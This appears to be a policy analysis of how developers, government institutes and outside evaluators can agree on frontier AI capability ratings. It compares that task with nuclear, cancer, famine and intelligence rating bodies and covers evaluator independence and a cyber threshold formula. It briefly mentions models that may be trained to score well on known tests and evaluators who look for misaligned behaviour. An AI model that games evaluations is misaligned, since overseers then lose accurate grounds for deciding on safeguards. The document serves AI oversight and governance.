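The IPC's tendency to rate low might not carry over to AI, because its cause is uncertain. If working groups undercount because they fear accusations of exaggeration, AI evaluators might err in the opposite direction, since critics would be quick to accuse them of being too lenient with developers. If groups choose the lower rating whenever the evidence conflicts, AI evaluators would probably do the same, and developers' commercial interests would add to the pressure to rate low. Precautionary ratings would counter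 that pressure, but they would increase the error if evaluators were already rating models too high.

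## What does agreement cost in speed and detail?

Getting several parties to agree takes time, and they often manage it by settling for vaguer wording or a narrower question. The first joint test by government institutes, in 2024, took up to seven weeks, even though it used an openly available model and three public benchmarks. For comparison, in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship model about ten weeks after its previous one.

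### Fukushima: a month from level 4 to level 7

Regulators rate nuclear accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. It is meant for telling the public promptly and consistently how serious an event is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped create the scale, but it relies on the affected country to rate the event.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan rated the accident at level 4 the next day (Dalton, 2011, *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4*). On March 14, France's nuclear regulator, ASN, assessed data that Japan had provided and rated the accident at level 5 or 6 (The Jerusalem Post, *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6*). A day later, ASN's president, André-Claude Lacoste, said it was "very clear" that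 the accident was at level 6 (The Jerusalem Post, *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6*).

Japan raised its rating to level 5 on March 18 and to level 7, the top of the scale, on April 12. According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), the second change was made because Japan's regulator, NISA, had a new estimate of the total radioactive release and now treated the accidents at three reactors as one event. In March it had rated each reactor separately at level 5.

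In a history that ASN (2023) published, Lacoste recalls declaring level 6 "immediately", while Japan was still at 3 or 4, but news reports show that he took a day to move from "5 or 6" to 6. He was still four weeks ahead of Japan's final change, which set the rating one level higher than his.

NISA didn't need any other country's agreement, so consensus didn't cause this delay. Official caution and the time it took to estimate the release probably contributed. Jeff Merrifield, a former US nuclear commissioner who by then worked in the industry, thought events had justified a higher rating "a week or two sooner". But he also argued in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (2011) that level 7 might be too high.

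A joint rating might have made matters worse, because if France and Japan had agreed to say nothing until they settled on a number, the public would not have heard ASN's warning in mid-March.

The slow rating did not delay the main protective measures. Before April 1, Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres and stopped them from consuming contaminated milk and spinach. The delay mostly harmed public understanding, because a jump to level 7 a month into the accident made people wonder whether it was getting worse. Nuclear News' *Director general to set out post-Fukushima action plan* (2011) reports that the head of the IAEA afterwards asked the scale's advisory committee how to make the scale a better communication tool. A late AI rating could do more damage, because developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to the rating.

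### How many models come out during one joint process?

Anthropic released flagship models 69 days apart, on September 1 and November 9, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, after a similar gap, in mid-November. At that pace, the two companies together release a flagship every five weeks on average. The table shows how many would come out during agreement processes of different lengths.

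| Process | Time taken | Flagship releases by the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release, under a US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | About 1 |
| First joint test by government institutes | Up to 7 weeks | 1 or 2 |
| Third joint test, from July 2025 to the detailed paper | At least 5 months | At least 4 |
| International AI Safety Report, from the first edition to the second | About 12 months | About 10 |
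| Government institutes' network, from its first meeting to its first best-practice guidance | 20 months | About 17 |

The US order calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models before release. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments. The group published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and shorter updates in October and November 2025. The updates cut the longest wait for new findings to about eight and a half months. At their autumn pace, the two companies would release about seven flagship models in that time.

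None of these processes produced a rating, and a review of a whole field doesn't have to keep up with every release. The joint tests are a better guide to how long a rating would take, but they may understate it. For the first test, technical staff from the US, UK and Singaporean institutes met weekly in October and November 2024, and Singapore AISI published the results on November 20. The institutes acknowledged that at least two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. They also didn't have to negotiate access to an unreleased model or decide what counts as dangerous.

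The models came out at uneven intervals, though the average was one every five weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI released theirs two days apart in September and about a week apart in November. A joint panel would have had two models to rate at once, then none from either company for nine weeks, then two more.

If a rating must come before release, the time between a developer's first warning and the launch matters more than the time between launches. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyber, and released the model 27 days later. A seven-week joint test starting that day would have finished on September 25, three weeks after the launch. To get a joint rating in time, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or involve the other parties before it had any reason for concern.

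Requiring every party to finish makes a deadline harder to meet. Suppose three evaluators each have an 80% chance of completing their tests within 30 days, and their delays are independent. The chance that all three finish in time is 51%, while the chance that at least two do is 90%. A panel that can issue a rating once two members agree is much more likely to meet the deadline, though it gives up the third member's evidence.

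Late findings can also be out of date. When the detailed paper on the July 2025 test came out in 2026, its result on token budgets no longer held for the newest models.

### Coarse scales and vague wording

Parties can agree more easily when the scale has few levels. Two Japanese bodies estimated the radioactive release from Fukushima in different ways. NISA analysed the state of the reactors, while the Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation measurements. NISA then converted both estimates into an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) gives 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) for NISA's estimate and 630,000 for the Commission's.

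The second estimate was 70% higher than the first, but both exceeded the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. The two bodies could therefore agree on the rating without settling which figure was right.

The rating lost detail by putting Fukushima at the same level as Chernobyl, which released about ten times as much radioactivity. Lower on the scale, each level is meant to represent a tenfold increase in severity, but 7 is the highest level, so METI had to explain the difference in words beside the rating.

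Wording can lose detail in the same way when many parties have to accept it. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of accepting a specific clause, such as "a model crosses the threshold if it completes the simulated attack in two of ten runs". If they decide independently, three parties will all accept it 73% of the time, thirteen 25% of the time, and thirty 4% of the time. If each party instead had a 99% chance of accepting a vaguer clause, all thirty would accept it 74% of the time. Real negotiators can bargain, so their chances are better, but whoever drafts the text still has a reason to choose the vaguer clause, and that reason is much stronger for a summit of thirty governments than for a panel of three.

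A survey of AI experts shows which details would be hardest to keep. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The averages fall as the statements become more specific or more binding:

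| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Thresholds should be numbers, or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Studies of how much AI helps people should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
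| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The respondents were clear that thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what would count as one. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, but noted that others use the term for abilities alone.

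Some of the disagreement was between respondents inside and outside the private sector. Those outside it tended to agree that capability thresholds should be derived from an unacceptable level of risk (0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). Those outside it also agreed more strongly that a company should notify an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold (1.33 against 0.50). A text that both groups would sign might have to leave out how thresholds are derived and weaken the duty to notify.

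The respondents also wanted panels of many stakeholders to set the thresholds (1.08), and firmly rejected leaving this to AI companies alone (−1.43). Their preferred process would therefore bring in more of the people who disagree about the details. The survey is limited evidence here because it recorded individual opinions, and nobody had to negotiate a shared text. It also predates the 2026 ratings, which may have changed some minds.

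The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an attempt at a shared text on research priorities, followed a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and colleagues wrote the first draft. The text describes carefully defined risk thresholds as an "area of mutual interest", where even competitors could gain by cooperating, but it proposes none and lists developing them as future work. A second Singapore meeting, in May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries, and the edition that followed still treats practical thresholds as a subject for research.

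The wording lost detail in some places and gained it in others between the two editions. The first had a section on the science of measurement, which called for more precise and repeatable tests. The second dropped that section but added a list of what evaluators should report, including the system version, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. Both editions had about the same number of participants, so comparing them cannot show the effect of adding signatories. They do suggest that a large group can agree on what to study, and even on how to report a test, well before it agrees on how much capability is too much.

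Smaller groups have made bolder proposals. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several "red lines" for AI, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One is that no AI system should be able, by itself, to carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". That is more concrete than a call for research, but an evaluator would still have to decide how large a loss is serious. The scientists also had less at stake than a developer would, since they weren't committing to withhold a product.

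A joint text can avoid vagueness by describing the disagreement. The *Singapore Consensus* quotes the International AI Safety Report's description of expert opinion on whether people might lose control of AI within several years. Some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more informative than a phrase all the experts could accept, such as "a potential concern". But a developer deciding whether to apply safeguards still needs a single answer.

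### Answering a narrower question

Experts can also agree without losing precision by leaving out the most disputed part of a question. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes panels that rate how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, but not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in IARC's top category because the evidence that each can cause cancer is convincing, even though smoking causes far more deaths.

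In March 2015 an IARC panel rated glyphosate, a common weedkiller, "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Both conclusions were about hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer. Their disagreement therefore can't be fully explained by the popular account that IARC rates hazard while a food regulator is concerned with risk, which also depends on exposure.

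The two bodies had also examined different evidence. IARC considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other chemicals, and used only publicly available research. The European regulator assessed glyphosate by itself and had access to unpublished industry studies.

The distinction between hazard and risk better explains the result of a third assessment. In May 2016, a joint panel of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. This is compatible with IARC's rating, because a substance may be capable of causing cancer but unlikely to do so in the amounts people eat. Many people still saw two panels linked to the WHO apparently contradicting each other.

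An AI panel could narrow its question by rating only what a model can do when evaluators try hard to draw out its abilities. Its members would not have to agree on how many attackers exist or how well their targets defend themselves, but the rating would omit the information a government most needs to decide how much protection is worth paying for. People might also read a high capability rating as a forecast of harm, just as they might take IARC's list to mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

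### What would reduce the costs?

Evaluators can save time by agreeing on their tests before they receive the model. After the 2024 exercise, the three institutes discussed registering their experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. If they had also fixed their settings beforehand, they would have avoided most of the discrepancy in their arithmetic scores.

But a fixed test can become outdated before anyone uses it, and Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations for a similar reason. Developers may also train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on a test they know about. Evaluators who all run the same program lose the chance to catch one another's mistakes.

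A provisional rating lets safeguards begin while the parties are still arguing. OpenAI began its extra monitoring of Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Even Japan's level 7 rating was provisional. METI said the official level would follow only after a subcommittee of experts gave its view and investigators established the causes.

A provisional rating gives up stability. If the panel later raises it, people may think the model has become more dangerous, as some thought the Fukushima accident had worsened when its rating was raised in April 2011, and if the panel lowers it, they may suspect that the developer applied pressure. A provisional rating that is too high makes the developer keep unnecessary safeguards for some weeks, while one that is too low could allow the release of downloadable weights, which nobody can recall.

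A standing panel could save the weeks that a new group spends choosing members, arranging security clearances and negotiating access. It could also record how it interpreted words such as "significantly" in earlier cases, which would make its later ratings more detailed and consistent. But people who work together for years with the same methods are more likely to make the same mistakes. Developers would also know whom to lobby, and conflicts of interest were among the strongest concerns of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed. A panel could limit both problems by replacing some of its members each year, but the new members would need time to learn the tests and might reopen settled questions.

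## How can disagreement among evaluators be handled?

Evaluators can remove some disagreements by running the same test in the same way, and they can narrow others by comparing estimates and reasons. If they still disagree, they can publish the disagreement, refer it to a panel, or apply the stricter rating in the meantime. It makes sense to try the easier procedures first, because a panel could waste weeks debating a difference in results caused by a token limit.

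### Fix the set-up and swap transcripts

Evaluators can agree on the code, the token budget and the number of runs before anyone receives the model. This deals with accidental differences, like those behind the 2024 arithmetic scores, but not with disagreement over what "significantly help" means.

Evaluators can each do half their runs with the common settings and half with the settings they think best, to avoid all making the same mistake without noticing. If their results match in the common runs but not in the others, the disagreement probably comes from elicitation.

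Sharing transcripts helps evaluators find the source of any remaining disagreement. Suppose one institute reports that a model completed an attack in 6 of 10 runs, and another reports 3 of 10. They swap transcripts and grade each other's runs. If the first institute also counts 3 successes in the second institute's transcripts, the two are grading the same way, and the gap comes from chance or from differences in set-up. If it counts 6, the second institute is grading more strictly, and more runs would not close the gap.

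Resolving disagreement mainly takes reading time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. Agents produce far more material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had six days on site and so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

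### Report the spread of results

Two evaluators can appear to disagree because one of them has reduced a range to a single phrase. In its public risk report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

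According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in its own assessment that autumn that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The width of that interval shows that the evidence leaves the rating open.

The parties also have to agree in advance which end of a range determines the rating. If a doubling were the only condition, Anthropic would be above the threshold at the top of METR's interval and below it at the bottom.

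Whether the rating uses the top or bottom end of the confidence interval also affects how much testing a developer will pay for. If a model fails all of its ten runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below 26%. Getting that limit down to 5% takes about 60 failures in a row. A developer that wants a low rating therefore has a reason to fund the extra fifty runs if the top end counts, but is better off with a few uninformative runs if the bottom end does.

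### Estimate separately, talk, then estimate again

Some disagreements are about quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many novices would succeed if the materials were not already on the bench. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of the Delphi method for such questions. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then see the anonymised answers, discuss why they differ, and revise their own in private. A facilitator averages the revised answers.

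Suppose the three parties rating Heron estimate how many novices out of 100 would complete the protocol with the model's help. The developer's best guess is 10, the independent evaluator's is 15 and the government institute's is 45. When they discuss their estimates, they learn that the institute assumed a stocked laboratory. It lowers its guess to 25, and the average falls from 23 to 17. The highest and lowest guesses now differ by 15 instead of 35, and the remaining gap is a real difference of opinion.

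Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which estimated 14 future events and measurements on the reef. Pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and the discussion round improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. However, the participants had no product that the answers could affect. A developer does, and it can keep its estimate low in both rounds regardless of the discussion between them.

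Equal averaging also gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by measured accuracy. The experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, giving a range for each. The organiser gives each expert one score for how often the truth falls where they said it would and another for how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and it drops to zero if the first score is too low.

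In a simplified version, two evaluators each give 90% ranges for ten seed questions. The first evaluator's ranges contain the true answer nine times and the second's four times. If each of the second evaluator's ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true answer, a result that bad would happen about once in 7,000 tries, so the second evaluator would get almost no weight in the final estimate.

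Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 professional studies by setting weights with most of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a score that combined accuracy and precision. The gain came from precision, as the performance-weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though their statistical accuracy was somewhat lower.

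AI evaluators have many possible seed questions, such as what another institute's test found, asked before the result is released. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model's help is "significant". The scoring also rewards honesty only on the seed questions. A developer could answer those carefully, earn a high weight and then use it to lower its own model's rating. No developer or institute appears to have published a capability rating made with either method.

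### Publish the split

When revised estimates still differ, the parties can publish each party's view. In May 2021 President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the origin of COVID-19. Their unclassified summary, released that August, listed their separate judgments rather than a joint answer. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from an infected animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three more could not settle on either explanation without further information.

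A vote count would have reduced this to five to one for an animal origin and left out that the lone dissenting agency was the most confident. The summary also recorded the judgements the agencies shared, including that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

With this format, people could see that each later change was one agency revising its view, not the whole government reversing itself. The Department of Energy moved from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin in 2023, and the CIA did the same in January 2025, both with low confidence.

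For Heron, a published split might read: "Developer: below, moderate confidence. Institute: above, low confidence. Independent evaluator: below, low confidence, because the test supplied the materials." This takes almost no effort to write, but it leaves unclear which protections the developer should switch on. The agencies assessing COVID-19 didn't have this problem because no safeguard depended on their views. People can also quote whichever party suits them, and a named institute may come under pressure to change its rating.

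### Refer the case to a standing panel

When evaluators disagree about the quality of the evidence, a panel can give a single answer. The Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts, does this for the IPC. It examines possible famine ratings, including those the analysts cannot agree on.

FEWS NET, a US-funded early-warning service and IPC partner, concluded that northern Gaza had possibly, if not likely, passed the famine thresholds in April 2024. In a review published on June 4, the committee did not find the analysis plausible, because the supporting evidence was too uncertain and did not converge. For example, FEWS NET had left some commercial and privately contracted deliveries out of its estimate of the food supply.

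The committee could catch an omission like that because it saw how the estimate was calculated. It could not make up for missing surveys, and it asked all sides to let researchers and aid workers in. Its decision left the area without a famine rating, so the lower rating stood while evidence was missing. An AI panel with the same default would favour a developer that withheld evidence.

The closest equivalent at an AI company covers disputes about access or redactions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit laboratory can take these disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The arrangement doesn't make the committee responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

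### Let the higher rating apply until the dispute is settled

A precautionary rating settles who has to prove what, which Heron's developer and the government institute disagreed about. If they agree to apply the higher rating in the meantime, the safeguards take effect and they can keep debating.

Developers have mostly used precautionary ratings to settle their own doubts. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards at the time, without determining that the model had crossed the biological threshold. In one trial, people using the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for earlier models but concluded that it could not do so for this one. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

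OpenAI made the same kind of decision twice that summer, for ChatGPT agent in July and for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. It treated both as High in biology and chemistry but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The objection is that rating a model "High" without evidence that it has crossed the threshold blurs what the rating means. Suppose missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Safeguards are then worth applying whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, where the expected losses are equal (1/11 × 10 = 10/11 × 1). If the label follows the same rule, a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous and one with a 99% chance would both be rated "High". If a rival used the label only after proof, its equally capable model would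 look safer.

People sometimes misread these ratings. In August, OpenAI was saying only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, but X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) ran a headline stating that the model had crossed the threshold. The headline turned out to be right, but nobody outside the company could have known that at the time.

Greater uncertainty can also raise a risk rating when the evidence of danger has hardly changed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on Webull, an investing site, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain. A reader who saw only the two labels would conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

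In a related complaint, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recalls that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. The company replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the levels now stood for increasingly strict safety measures. The precautionary rating came later, so it didn't cause this change. After the revision, "ASL-3" described the measures Anthropic had taken to protect the model rather than the model's capabilities.

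Developers could avoid most of the confusion by reporting the safeguards and the state of the evidence separately. Heron's entry could be "High safeguards; crossing not shown; review after the study with six hundred volunteers". The review condition matters because a developer that has already paid for the safeguards has little reason to fund an expensive study that might confirm it needs them. Without a date or a named test, a provisional rating can easily become permanent, and the safeguards would keep blocking harmless questions about biology even though nobody had shown that the blocks were necessary.

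### Can an outside evaluator dissent in public?

Several of these procedures depend on evaluators being free to publish views the developer dislikes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

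On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, so it lets evaluators see that information and report their reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it can require redactions in what it called narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

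METR is the only evaluator with those terms. SecureBio, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is on the lowest of three tiers. It is the outside reviewer best placed to dispute a biological rating, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, a safety laboratory whose team will spend four months at OpenAI. The table compares Apollo's and Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

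| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts |
| Staff | May talk to METR as they would to a colleague | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
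| What OpenAI or Anthropic can remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information; also all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether the redactions were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

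"Other non-public information" is a very broad category, since an embedded evaluator's job is to see things that are not public. The ban on publishing about internal-only models matters even more for ratings, because a Critical rating already has consequences during development, when Transluce could not publish anything about the model. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

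Apollo faces an extra restriction. It can publish what it learns in conversation, such as an employee's remark that a test stopped early, only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee without prior approval approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

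The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask assessors to delay publication. Reuters' account of METR's terms at Anthropic mentions no such power. New flagship models come out about every ten weeks, so a dissent delayed by two months could appear at about the same time as the next model.

OpenAI's first assessments would not produce a dissent about a capability rating, because they cover alignment and safeguards. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four assessors is assigned to check a decision like the one that rated Astra Critical.

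Formal freedom to publish may not be enough to make an evaluator independent if the developer picks and pays it. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Evaluators can also be connected through other funders. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, belong to a network that grew on money from the effective altruism movement, and that some people are involved with several of them. Their findings may still be right, but agreement between two such evaluators is weaker evidence than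 agreement between unconnected ones.

METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public more than once. In May 2026 it published a review of the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's rating stood, but METR expected the company to correct its public report.

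No outside evaluator appears to have formally issued a rating opposite to a developer's. The disagreement over Anthropic's July models came closer to that, although METR said only that a crossing of the threshold was plausible. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, based on her reading of her colleagues' companion report and Anthropic's policy.

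METR could publish its verdict but not most of its reasons. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

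He also promised a report on how well Anthropic had followed its own policy. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's dissent influenced that statement.

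## Can a common threshold be written so that every evaluator applies it alike?

Evaluators can apply a threshold the same way if it specifies a test, how to run it and a passing score. It is harder to choose a score that also reflects how dangerous a model is. The UK government has advised companies to define thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites this advice and proposes that standards bodies define a list of component abilities that every company could adopt.

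The most developed attempt to write a common threshold is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026. Anterola and colleagues want a common floor with a shared measurement procedure, which outsiders could check now and a regulator could enforce later. They tried to write a floor for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and arrived at a usable rule for all but biological weapons. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds instead on a single measure of how well a model predicts text.

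### Turning ability into expected harm

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start from expected annual harm: attempts (N) times the chance of success (P) times the harm per success (h). They calculate it for each route an attacker could take, with and without AI, and add up the differences:

added harm = s × Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

The factor s stands for the release condition. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service, higher for a model with downloadable weights, and lower for a model available only to vetted customers.

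Here is an invented example with two routes:

| Route | Without AI | With AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 10,000 × 10% × $2,000 = $2 million | 15,000 × 10% × $2,000 = $3 million | $1 million |
| Ransomware | 50 × 20% × $1 million = $10 million | 60 × 30% × $1 million = $18 million | $8 million |

With public access, the model adds $9 million of harm a year. If making the weights downloadable doubles the harm, because people can copy the model and strip out its safeguards, the total is $18 million. Suppose the limit is $1 million and the developer wants to serve only vetted customers. An evaluator who thinks vetting lets through 5% of the misuse estimates $450,000 of harm and approves. Another who thinks it lets through 20% estimates $1.8 million and objects, although the two agree completely about what the model can do.

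Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that public access to it would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. The researchers took the $1 billion figure from Californian law, which applies it to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference for an annual total.

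They based these figures on an estimate of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime losses, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They split that estimate among ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to the total, and chose their own values for the effects of AI and the release factors. They describe all these inputs as illustrative and say that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. They also left out any help that AI gives to defenders.

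Two reasonable methods can give very different values for the same input. For attacks on large companies, the authors set the chance of success at 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated intrusion in 6 of 10 runs. When they instead multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They call the sevenfold gap an open question.

The $67.9 billion total also gives no reason to draw the line at the first completed intrusion, where the paper draws it. About 73% of the total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and business email scams. If the model had never completed the simulated intrusion, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference figure. The paper says its cyber floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

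### The cyber floor

The floor uses The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. A developer would have to apply enhanced safeguards once a model's rate of full completions was distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would all use the same software set-up and a budget of 100 million tokens, and would register the number of runs in advance.

Anterola and colleagues chose "any completion" over a minimum rate such as 5% because no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack, and because people would argue over any percentage. They also wanted to stop a rating from depending on a single lucky run, so they place a model above the floor only if the lower bound of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for its completion rate exceeds zero.

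That safeguard doesn't work. With one success in ten runs, the lower bound of the 95% interval is the true success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.003

This is above zero, so one success is enough. This holds for any number of runs, because the lower bound is zero only when a model never succeeds. More runs make a lucky success more likely. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of crossing the floor in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred.

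A single success proves that the model can complete the attack, provided the test was working properly, and a cautious regulator might want no further evidence. But under an "any success" rule, two evaluators with ten runs each would still disagree about 45% of the time over a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts.

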